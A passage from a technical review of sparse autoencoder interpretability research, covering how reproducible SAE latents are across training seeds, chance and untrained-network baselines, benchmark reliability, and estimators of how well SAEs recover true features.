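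On Llama, SAEs of five designs needed many more latents to reconstruct a manifold than it has dimensions, so they were in the diluted state. Among the latents for calendar years, some were active for years ending in a particular digit, and others indicated the decade. In synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, SAEs captured the manifolds best when about four latents were active at a time. How an SAE divides up a concept therefore depends on the chosen sparsity as well as on the network.

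Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that tiling can require very many latents. If a feature has $d$ dimensions and size $t$, and an SAE can use only $k<d$ latents for it at a time, then reconstructing it with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ requires at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ does not depend on the error. For a ring with one active latent at a time, halving the error requires about twice as many latents. Keeping the error within a tenth of the radius takes 32 evenly spaced latents, whereas three are enough for no error at all if two can be active together.

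They also prove that the L1 penalty favours extra directions even when the existing latents already span the plane, for the same reason that it favours absorption. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that tiling a circle with more latents slightly lowers the loss, and suggests that SAEs may do this instead of learning rarer features.

To avoid such fragmentation, Dalili and Mahdavi replace single latents with groups that each have their own small subspace. They selected 77 latents of an ordinary SAE that responded to month names in the language model Mistral-7B. The 12 that contributed most to representing months accounted for only 28 per cent of the set's activation on those words. With their method, two of eight selected groups accounted for 67 per cent, and the months formed a complete ring in calendar order inside one of them.

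Tiling doesn't always cause measured instability. If two runs each place 12 evenly spaced latents around a flat ring, every latent in one run is within 15 degrees of a latent in the other. Their cosine similarity is at least about 0.97, so all the latents count as shared even if only the seed determined their positions. In higher dimensions, latents can differ more between runs. In four dimensions, for example, a rotated set of perpendicular directions can have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with every direction in the original set. The manifold argument therefore explains instability best for concepts that occupy several dimensions and have few latents.

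### Good explanations for latents that only one run found

Paulo and Belrose asked whether unshared latents have a recognisable meaning. They had the language model Llama 3.1 70B write a short explanation of each latent from examples of text that activates it. The same model then used the explanation to predict which of 200 new examples would activate the latent; half of them did. Latents found in more runs had better explanations on average, but many latents found in only one run also had good explanations. One of these was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Predictions based on its explanation were 86.5 per cent correct, although its counterpart in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. This is an extreme case, because Paulo and Belrose looked for pairs in which one latent had a good explanation and the other a bad one.

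A high explanation score shows that a latent responds to a pattern people can describe. A researcher who trains only one SAE, or keeps only the latents shared across runs, can miss such patterns. But the score doesn't show that the network represents the pattern as a unit or uses it. For example, one run might learn a latent for Monday and Tuesday, and another a latent for Tuesday and Wednesday. Both latents would have accurate explanations, even if the network represents all seven days on one ring.

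In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, explanations of unstable latents often concerned spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while those of stable latents more often concerned phrases and grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 and 32.0 per cent respectively. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88 per cent accuracy. Stable latents were also about 4.5 times as likely to have an explanation with a perfect score. Spelling patterns may still be real features, since GPT-2 receives many words in pieces and has to combine them.

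### When two latents are the same feature

One-to-one matching can't represent a case in which one run splits a latent that another run keeps whole. Suvorikova and colleagues propose a graded comparison based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. They give each latent a weight, which is its mean squared activation as a share of its SAE's total. The cost of moving weight from latent $j$ to latent $k$ depends on how similarly they activate:

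$$c_{jk}=2\left(1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}}\right),$$

where $h_j$ and $h_k$ are their activation values. An algorithm then finds a cheap way to move all the weight of one SAE onto the latents of the other, with a penalty that favours spreading the weight out. The result is the share of each latent that each latent in the other run accounts for.

If run B splits a latent into two that carry 70 and 30 per cent of its squared activation, the shares in the ideal case are the same. In SAEs trained on a very small language model, two latents from different runs both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". Of the first latent's weight, 98.75 per cent went to the second, but this made up only 54.76 per cent of the second latent's weight. The second latent therefore seems to cover nearly everything the first does, and more.

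The method handles splitting better than rotation. In the example with three latents per run, it would assign about half of each latent's weight to each of its two neighbours in the other run, and would measure a considerable mismatch although both runs describe the same plane. The result also depends on the texts used, because they determine the weights and the activation similarities. Suvorikova and colleagues say that the shares "do not by themselves establish semantic identity" or show that latents have equal effects on the model's output.

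*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) directly compares the effects of matched latents in two image models. Li removed a latent's contribution, separately removed that of its match from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. In the three main settings, 12, 41 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, and every passing pair had encoder and decoder cosine similarities above 0.7. But in the setting with the fewest passes, 208 of the 512 pairs above 0.7 on both measures failed.

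Li also tried to replace each poor match with a weighted sum of the contributions of all latents in the second SAE. At most 11 of these replacements passed in any setting, out of 544 to 2,048 poor matches. If a latent had simply split into several latents in the second SAE, their contributions would add up to that of the original, so simple splitting explains few of the poor matches.

The result is less informative about rotation, because the weights can scale a contribution but can't rotate it. Suppose that in this section's first example the amounts along $a_1$ and $a_2$ are uncorrelated and equally strong. The best weighted sum of the contributions of $b_1$ and $b_2$ then has a squared error half as large as the squared size of $a_1$'s contribution. That error would exceed a limit of one quarter, even though both pairs span the same plane.

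### What is real if only the subspace returns

If real features are the directions that generated the data, a recurring subspace can have two explanations. It may contain several true directions that the SAEs failed to separate, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic model, or it may be a single feature with several dimensions, in which case no choice of axes within it is more correct than another. The seed test gives the same result in both cases. Clustering the activations might help tell them apart, but not always, because the seven days of the week arranged on one ring would also form seven clusters.

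If real features are those that the network uses, a subspace can be real even when no single latent in it is reproducible. The experiments on days of the week support this for a few concepts that researchers chose in advance, but they don't show that GPT-2's unstable latents belong to such subspaces. The explanations of those latents mostly mention word fragments, not days or colours, and removing the latents had little effect on average.

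If "real" means canonical, unstable latents fail because they are not unique, but the subspace they share could still be unique. That subspace has to be small for its stability to be informative, because all runs share the whole activation space. Researchers also need a repeatable way to decide which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents for days, colours and temperature. They found that decoder similarity failed to group the latents correctly and that two measures based on which latents are active together worked best, but they warn that such grouping is still unreliable. To test whether the subspaces are unique, researchers could group the latents separately in each run and compare the subspaces the groups span.

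## Controls: chance, untrained networks and random features

Even dictionaries that have learned nothing agree to some extent, so a stability score needs a baseline. The simplest baseline is the agreement between random directions. Researchers have also trained SAEs on untrained networks, and SAEs with some of their own weights fixed at random values.

### How well two random dictionaries match

In a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions this is 0.036. But a matching rule compares each latent with thousands of candidates and keeps the best. The largest of 16,384 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 4 standard deviations above the mean, so the best match has a cosine of about 4 × 0.036 = 0.14. For $n$ latents, a rough formula is

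$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \cos(d,d'_j)\big]\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}} ,$$

which runs slightly high (0.16 in this example). More exact values are:

| Dimensions | 16,384 latents | 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 768 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 2,304 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The similarity expected by chance depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of latents. An average similarity of 0.34 would be at chance level in 128 dimensions but well above it in 2,304.

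Averages such as PW-MCC need this correction for chance. Counts of latents above a cut-off of 0.7 hardly need it, because the probability that two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more is below $10^{-100}$. Chance also can't explain the PW-MCC of 0.82 that Song and colleagues found on Pythia-160M, which also has 768 dimensions.

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives the chance level from the statistics of the largest of many random values, and its predictions came within 0.03 per cent of measured values. The paper reports agreement as a multiple of chance, which can mislead when comparing models with different numbers of dimensions. SAEs on a small network that had learned arithmetic modulo 113 reached an average best match of 0.73, or 2.44 times chance, while SAEs on Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. But chance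 is about 0.30 in the small network's 128 dimensions and at most about 0.13 in Pythia-410M's 1,024, so Pythia-410M's average best match was lower, no more than about 0.6. A chance correction like the one by Nogueira and colleagues gives 0.61 for the small network and at most about 0.54 for Pythia-410M.

Directions spread evenly over the whole space are also an easy baseline to beat. Activations vary more along some directions than others, and two dictionaries that only follow this pattern will agree more than two whose directions are spread evenly. If the latents occupied 100 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the chance level for 16,384 latents would rise from 0.14 to about 0.38.

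A stricter control is an SAE trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. Li trained such SAEs for image models. On one layer, they left 10.6 per cent of the variance in the real activations unexplained, compared with 9.6 per cent for SAEs trained on those activations. But removing a latent from an ordinary SAE rarely had the same effect as removing its match from a control SAE. The covariance of the activations can therefore account for much of an SAE's reconstruction without producing equivalent latents.

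### Converged reconstruction with chance-level agreement

A 2026 study, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, compares every stability score with its chance level. In some runs that used little computing time and a stored set of activations, the reconstruction error had apparently stopped improving while the similarity of decoder directions between seeds was still within 1.5 per cent of its chance level. Longer training raised this similarity, but agreement in the latents' activations and effects lagged behind.

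Liu found the same delay in the arithmetic network. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. Stopping training once reconstruction levelled off would have left a dictionary that no other seed reproduced.

A proof in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how this is possible. Suppose that all activations lie along a single direction $v$. Run A has two latents, at 80 degrees on either side of $v$, and run B has two at the same angle but in a plane perpendicular to A's. In each run, equal amounts of the two latents add up to a multiple of $v$, so both runs reconstruct the data perfectly (each also has the two opposite latents, for negative multiples). Yet every latent in A has an absolute cosine of only about 0.03 with every latent in B. With an L1 penalty, a single latent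 along $v$ would be the better solution, because it needs a much smaller total activation. For a TopK SAE that can use two latents, the loss is the same whether it uses one latent along $v$ or the two angled ones.

Korznikov and colleagues observed something similar in practice with a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B. After 5 per cent of training, its explained variance was 0.80, close to the final 0.86, but most of its decoder directions were still near their random starting points. Such latents can't match across seeds. But if the runs share a seed, two latents that each keep a cosine of 0.84 with the same starting point have a cosine of about 0.7 with each other, even if training moved them in unrelated directions.

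Training methods can also produce agreement above chance. Some recipes restart dead latents with new directions. In Liu's experiment, this raised agreement to 0.888 by the tenth pass, but it then fell below that of runs without restarts. One likely reason for the rise is that such recipes often take the new directions from poorly reconstructed activations, which may be similar in every run. Comparison with random directions would not reveal this problem, but measuring agreement several times during training would.

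### Trained and untrained networks

A comparison with random directions tests whether SAEs agree more than they would by chance, but not whether the agreement reflects anything the language model learned. Regularities in the text or the network's architecture could also produce agreement. To separate these from learning, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, keeping the architecture and SAE settings the same. They call this a dead-salmon baseline, after a brain-imaging study in which uncorrected statistics showed apparent activity in a dead fish.

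In the trained GPT-2, a large share of latents were stable over a wide range of cosine cut-offs. The stable share was much smaller in the random GPT-2, where most latents were unstable.

Automatic explanation scores did not reliably distinguish the two networks, because SAEs on the random GPT-2 could also score highly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had already found that explanation scores and reconstruction were similar for trained and random networks in many settings. They tested Pythia models of many sizes and randomised the weights in several ways.

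An earlier version of their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), offers two possible reasons. The input may already be a sparse mixture of features that a random network largely preserves, or the network may create or amplify such structure. For example, in the first case, an untrained network still gives each token its own random vector, so a latent can detect a particular word and have an accurate explanation even though the network has learned nothing about the word.

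Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison is among the best evidence that stability carries information. It used the same SAE training procedure for both networks, so that procedure alone can't explain the stable latents. They depend on structure that GPT-2's own training put into its activations.

The comparison doesn't show that each stable latent is a correct unit of that structure. If every SAE learned the absorbed dictionary from the "lion" example, the error would be stable on the trained network and absent from the untrained one, so it would pass the test.

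Low stability on the untrained network doesn't prove that it lacks true features either. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and in an untrained network their random vectors generate the activations. An SAE with 16,384 latents can't give each token its own latent, so different runs may learn different tokens or mixtures of tokens.

Comparing stability on trained and untrained networks is informative only for methods whose results depend on the seed, since PCA would be perfectly stable on both. A design that is more stable than TopK, such as an SAE with an L1 penalty, therefore needs its own comparison with an untrained network before we can attribute its extra stability to what the language model learned.

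### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their frozen-decoder baseline fixes each latent's decoder direction at its random starting value and trains the rest of the SAE. The frozen-encoder baseline fixes the random directions that determine when each latent responds, and trains the thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen baseline lets decoder directions move, but keeps each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

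They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on standard benchmarks. Sparse probing selects the latent that best separates texts that contain a concept from texts that don't, then measures how accurately a classifier can detect the concept from that latent. Causal editing transfers latent values from one input to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and tests whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

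The abstract reports that the baselines nearly match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But these figures come from different baselines. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
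| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The interpretability and editing figures come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing figure comes from the strictly frozen one. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure.

Guessing scores 0.5 on these benchmarks' interpretability and probing tests. The editing score averages two parts, whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing fails the first and passes the second, so it should also score about 0.5. One baseline on Llama 3 8B supports this, scoring 0.485 on editing despite an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of 0.5. The frozen decoder in the table keeps most of the trained SAE's gain over 0.5 in probing (0.19 of 0.22)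 but only about a quarter in editing (0.05 of 0.22).

The soft-frozen decoder does best on editing, but it is far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start still has a component of length 0.6 that can point anywhere perpendicular to the start. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has a probability below $10^{-315}$ of lying within the permitted range of any latent. This rules out close matches but still allows moderate ones. With 73,728 random starts in 2,304 dimensions, the best-placed latent starts at a cosine of about 0.09 with the feature and can tilt to about 0.67, which is nearly the usual cut-off for a match.

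Small gaps between scores are also hard to interpret. One set of 30 comparisons between trained SAEs and frozen variants covered two language models and several layers and designs, with three seeds each. The trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30, but were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three seeds, a real difference can fail to reach significance.

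Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited a widely used set of sparse autoencoder benchmarks and found that two should not be used at their standard settings and that the others were noisier than researchers had assumed. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that automatic explanation scores depend heavily on how researchers set up the scoring. A difference such as 0.87 versus 0.90 is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

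Even so, the baselines show that an SAE can score well on a benchmark with poor feature directions. Likewise, in the same paper's synthetic experiment, three of four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features despite good reconstruction. Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs trained on 5 million tokens also came close to the 500-million-token reference on sparse probing, even where hardly any latents matched.

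The frozen-decoder baseline would fail a test of stability across seeds. Each run would draw new random directions, so their average best match would be about 0.09 and practically none would be shared. The soft-frozen baseline would probably fail too. If two runs each had a latent with a cosine of 0.67 to the same feature, and the latents' remaining components were unrelated, the cosine between the two latents would be only about 0.45.

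But this works only if each run draws new random directions. If every run used the same frozen random dictionary, PW-MCC and every latent's reappearance probability would be 1, even though the SAEs had learned none of the directions.

### Latents that match a true feature but do nothing

Recovery scores such as GT-MCC compare only directions, so a latent can score perfectly without ever being active when its feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this in a small network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions. The network learned to represent 22 of them and dropped the 10 least important. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity. Bal then measured how removing or steering with each matched latent changed the network's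 output.

In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents were inert, meaning they were never active when their feature was present. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 were inert. Some inert latents had a cosine similarity of nearly 1 with their feature.

One cause is that the network stores some pairs of features in opposite directions. Suppose feature A is (1, 0) and feature B is (−1, 0). A latent along (−1, 0) has an absolute cosine of 1 with both. When only A is present, the encoder computes a negative value for this latent and sets it to zero, so removing the latent changes nothing. The latent can still be used to steer, because subtracting its direction from the activation adds A. Bal found five such pairs, in which removal had no effect but steering changed the intended feature far more than other features.

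PW-MCC and GT-MCC also use absolute values, so they share this weakness. Keeping the sign would avoid this error for SAEs whose latents can't be negative, but it would not remove the other cause Bal identifies, which is that other latents can fill the $k$ active places in a poor TopK SAE.

Bal counts a feature as recovered at an absolute cosine of 0.90, which is very strict in hundreds of dimensions but less so in this experiment's 8. A random dictionary of 128 latents would recover about 11 per cent of features by this standard. The TopK SAE with 13 active latents also recovered 11 per cent, no better than chance, while the one with 4 active latents recovered all 22 features.

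Bal also tested a published GPT-2 SAE on 83 concepts. Only seven had a sufficiently close latent, and one of those latents was inert. Seven is too few to estimate a rate, but the result shows that the problem also occurs outside toy models.

In experiments on image models, Li copied each SAE and swapped the encoder weights among the copy's latents, leaving every decoder direction unchanged. Each latent's decoder direction therefore had a cosine similarity of 1 with that of its counterpart in the original SAE, but no pair passed the test of having nearly the same effect when removed.

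The reason is visible in a formula for the difference between two latents' contributions to the activations, relative to the size of the first:

$$\text{error}=1+r^2-2rc\rho .$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activation values across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li's limit for a pass is an error of 0.25, which requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87 even at the most favourable $r$. A pair with the usual minimum decoder cosine of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51, however well its activations agree. Computing this error takes much less work than running the rest of the network for every removal, and it mispredicted the result for at most 1.3 per cent of matched pairs in any of Li's three main settings.

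## Estimating recovery in a trained model whose true features are unknown

Statisticians can't compute F and G on real data either, but Yu and colleagues estimate them by comparing the selected variables with those in a weighted set of candidate models. Nobody seems to have published a version of this estimator for SAEs. The adaptation below is untested, but it shows which parts of the method carry over from variable selection.

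### From candidate models to candidate dictionaries

Let $A$ be the SAE we want to assess, with $n$ latents. The candidates $A^1,\dots,A^K$ are other SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds, sizes and sparsity levels, and candidate $k$ has $n_k$ latents. SAEs have no shared list of variables, so we replace the number of variables in common with $m_k$, the number of one-to-one matches between $A$ and $A^k$ with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, the estimates are

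$$\hat F(A)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\frac{2m_k}{n+n_k},\qquad \hat G(A)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\frac{m_k}{\sqrt{n\,n_k}} .$$

The estimated precision is the weighted average of $m_k/n$, and the estimated recall is that of $m_k/n_k$.

The proof that the original estimator is accurate relies on the fact that two selections close to the true set must be close to each other. Matching doesn't guarantee this, because two latents can both match the same true feature at a cosine cut-off of 0.7 and still be perpendicular to each other. The estimate also depends on whether we compare the latents' directions or their effects on the model's output. Li suggests reporting how many matched pairs have nearly the same effect, alongside how many have a high cosine. On the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs with nearly the same effect rose from layer 6 to layer 11, so an $\hat F$ based on effects would depend on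 the layer too.

Dictionary size causes a bigger problem. The Lasso's data help determine how many variables it selects, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the researcher chooses an SAE's size, which is distinct from the unknown number of features. In the SAE with 512 latents on Gemini's embeddings, 91.8 per cent of the latents matched when the seed changed. Its $F$ is therefore 0.92 against a candidate of the same size, but would be at most about 0.03 against a candidate with 32,768 latents, even if all 512 matched. The estimate depends mainly on how much weight each size gets.

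The condition for accuracy, weak consistency, has the same problem. If there are $N$ true features and candidate $k$ matches $m_k^*$ of them, the condition requires

$$\sum_k w_k\,\frac{n_k+N-2m_k^*}{N}\to 0 .$$

Each fraction is at least $|n_k-N|/N$. With 100,000 true features and candidate dictionaries of 16,384 latents each, the sum stays above 0.83 however much data we use. The sum can be small only if some candidates have close to $N$ latents and those candidates carry most of the weight.

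### Equal weights give a stability score

The simplest choice is to train $K$ candidates with the same settings as $A$ but new seeds, and give each a weight of $1/K$. All dictionaries then have $n$ latents, and the estimates reduce to

$$\hat F(A)=\hat G(A)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{m_k}{n}.$$

This estimate is the average fraction of shared latents. With nearest-neighbour matching, it becomes the mean reappearance probability. If we add up cosines instead of counting matches, it becomes the average PW-MCC. Estimated precision and recall are equal, so we can't use the estimate to distinguish an SAE that learns false features from one that learns too few.

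The shared fraction estimates recall correctly if every latent is correct and each run finds each of the $N$ true features with probability $r$, independently of the other runs. Each run then finds $rN$ features and two runs share $r^2N$, so the shared fraction is $r$. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population from the fraction of a second catch that they marked in the first. If some animals are easier to catch than others, the two catches overlap more than this reasoning assumes, and the population estimate is too low.

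SAEs probably have this problem, because some features are much easier to learn than others. Suppose there are 1,000 true features and each SAE has 500 latents. Every run finds the same 450 features, and its other 50 latents match no true feature and no latent in another run. Precision is 0.9, recall is 0.45, $F$ is 0.6 and $G$ is 0.64. But any two runs share 450 of their 500 latents, so all four quantities are estimated as 0.9. Every run misses the same 550 features, so comparing the runs cannot detect them.

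The theorem by Peng and colleagues predicts that dictionaries recover the most common features first, which is a reason to expect such shared omissions. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of features that the theorem guarantees will be recovered grows only with the square root of dictionary size, although dictionaries recovered many more in simulations. Larger candidates would reveal some of the missing features, but candidates of other designs might not, since three of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on synthetic data recovered almost exclusively the most common features.

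*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 per cent of latents were stable across seeds at $k=64$, 56 per cent at $k=128$ and almost none at $k=256$. If all sparsity levels have equal weight, including candidates with $k=256$ would probably lower the estimate for every SAE, correct or not, so we need weights that favour good candidates.

### Weighting by reconstruction

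Yu and colleagues' ARM weights depend on how well each candidate predicts data it was not fitted to. The closest equivalent for SAEs is reconstruction of held-out activations, but it has several problems.

ARM weights each SAE by the likelihood of the held-out data, which is extremely sensitive to small differences in fit when the sample is large. Suppose two SAEs explain 0.892 and 0.891 of the variance in 1,000 activations with 768 entries each. If we treat the errors as independent Gaussian noise, the first SAE gets more than $10^{1500}$ times the weight of the second. $\hat F$ is then just the overlap with the SAE that reconstructs best, and it is 1 if that SAE is $A$ itself. We could soften the weights, but we would have to decide by how much.

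ARM also penalises large models, with a formula that depends on the number of available variables. That number is undefined for SAEs because their latents can point in any direction.

More fundamentally, good reconstruction doesn't imply correct features. Leaving a relevant variable out of a regression usually worsens its predictions of a separate outcome, but an SAE predicts its own input. A wrong dictionary can do this better than the true one, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment when L0 was set too low. Held-out data would not correct this, because the wrong dictionary also reconstructs new activations better.

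Reconstruction can also be nearly the same for very different dictionaries. On DINOv2, with the smallest dictionaries and about 32 active latents, Choi and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs both explained 0.96 of the variance and Matryoshka SAEs explained 0.95. The average similarity of matched directions between seeds was 0.90 for TopK, 0.83 for BatchTopK and 0.67 for Matryoshka.

### Weighting by benchmark scores

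Benchmarks that test interpretability might provide better weights if their scores track recovery and are repeatable. Chanin tested a set of benchmarks called SAEBench for both properties in the May 2026 audit mentioned in the previous section.

To measure repeatability, Chanin ran each benchmark five times on one SAE, changing only the benchmark's seed. Chanin used the spread of the scores to calculate how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95 per cent level. To measure validity, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and computed the rank correlation between their GT-MCC and their scores on synthetic versions of the benchmarks.

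The table includes the probing and editing tests from the previous section and two benchmarks that remove latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether removing latents corrects a biased classifier, such as one that relies on gender to identify professions. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether removing latents harms one classifier but not others.

| Benchmark | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with GT-MCC |
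|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing with 113 datasets, one latent | 0.004 | not tested separately |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.039 | 0.60 |
| Automatic explanations | 0.016 | not testable |
| Causal editing (combined score) | 0.004 | not testable |

Sparse probing accuracy had the strongest correlation with recovery, reaching 0.87 when the targets were combinations of features and the classifier could use 16 latents. But when the targets were single features, also with 16 latents, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 while GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so accuracy hardly separates good SAEs from mediocre ones.

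SCR and TPP are much less reliable. At the standard setting of 10 latents for both, an ideal SAE with the true directions and activation values had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, and TPP's correlation with GT-MCC was about zero. With 500 latents, TPP's correlation was 0.60, but it was 0.71 for features that the SAEs were too small to include.

Differences between training seeds add more noise. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than the noise, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several of the other 27 scores, a different variant did best with each seed.

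Sparse probing is therefore the best available source of weights, but it would not solve the problem of shared omissions. All 35 synthetic SAEs had 4,096 latents, so the audit doesn't show whether probing can detect that a dictionary is too small. On language models, the benchmark tests for attributes that people have labelled, such as language or profession, so an SAE that misses thousands of rare features could still score well.

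### Controlling false selections

The closest published attempt at error control for SAE latents addresses a different question. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for latents in an SAE on Pythia-70M that help predict whether a film review is positive. Each of the 512 most active latents was paired with a "knockoff", an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other latents but adds no information about the label. Enkhbayar then fitted a classifier with an L1 penalty to the latents and knockoffs together, and computed

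$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j| ,$$

where $\beta_j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ are the coefficients of latent $j$ and its knockoff. An irrelevant latent is as likely to have a negative $W_j$ as a positive one. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. With a target of at most 10 per cent false selections, the method selected 129 latents.

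Enkhbayar describes the other 383 latents as noise or spurious correlations, but they could be true features that are unrelated to sentiment. A latent that mixes two true features can also pass the test if the mixture predicts sentiment. The method controls false selections but not omissions. Its guarantee assumes the distribution of the latents is known, and Enkhbayar approximated it as Gaussian, although SAE activations are mostly zero and never negative.

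### Pooling latents from several seeds

Stability selection combines many runs and keeps what recurs. In the closest counterpart for SAEs, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several seeds and built a dictionary from those that reappeared most often.

This method always fills the dictionary, whereas stability selection keeps only candidates that pass a threshold. Only about half of an ordinary SAE's latents were stable, so the method fills the remaining slots with less stable ones. In one example, the selected latents had reappearance probabilities as low as about 0.3.

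The new dictionary was roughly as good as an ordinary SAE on four benchmarks. It scored higher on explanation (0.850 versus 0.818) and probing accuracy (0.673 versus 0.656), but lower on SCR (0.258 versus 0.269) and TPP (0.090 versus 0.107). Judging by Chanin's thresholds, which come from a different SAE, only the difference in explanation score is clearly larger than the noise. Dictionaries filled with random latents from the same pool reconstructed about as well or slightly worse, so choosing the most recurrent latents made little difference to reconstruction.

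The threshold determines what happens to rare features. Suppose there are 20,000 true features. Every run finds the 10,000 common ones, finds each of the 10,000 rare ones with a probability of 0.3, and adds 3,000 false latents that no other run repeats. On average, ten runs give:

| Latents kept | Precision | Recall | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, unfiltered | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Found in any of the ten runs | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
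| Found in at least two | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Found in at least six | 1 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Keeping only the latents that appear in a majority of runs discards about 95 per cent of the rare features and gives a lower $F$ than a single run. Keeping those that appear in at least two runs works very well, but only because no two runs share a false latent. If every run had the same 3,000 false latents, none of these thresholds would remove them, and the $F$ for "at least two" would fall to 0.89.

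Filtering for stability may not require several runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that six statistics computed from one SAE predicted, with an AUROC of 0.869, which of its latents were stable. The AUROC is the probability that a random stable latent gets a higher score than a random unstable one. A filter based on these predictions would use less compute, but it would discard the same rare features.

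Ensembling instead keeps all the latents. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) averaged the reconstructions of eight SAEs trained with different seeds, a method they call naive bagging. They prove that this is equivalent to one large SAE containing all the latents, each with an eighth of its original activation. In their second method, boosting, each new SAE learns to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed.

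Gadgil and colleagues measure stability as the average of each latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in the four other runs. On Pythia-160M, stability was 0.73 for bagging, 0.68 for boosting, and 0.20 for a single SAE with as many latents as the ensemble. Bagging more SAEs doesn't change any latent, but it gives each one more possible matches, so stability rises with the size of the ensemble even if the features are no better. The comparison with the large SAE is fairer because the number of latents is the same, but it doesn't test whether the features are correct either. Gadgil and colleagues leave whether ensembles identify features better to future work.

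Bagging also keeps near-duplicates. In an SCR test that removed 20 latents related to gender, bagging did worse than the large SAE on all four pairs of professions. Gadgil and colleagues suggest this happened because similar latents remained after the removal, though SCR is one of the benchmarks Chanin advises against.

### Models with partly known features

Board games provide a partial substitute for knowing a model's true features. Researchers have trained small language models on lists of chess or Othello moves, without showing them the board. Simple classifiers can predict the position of nearly every piece from these models' activations, so researchers know some of the information that a good SAE should capture.

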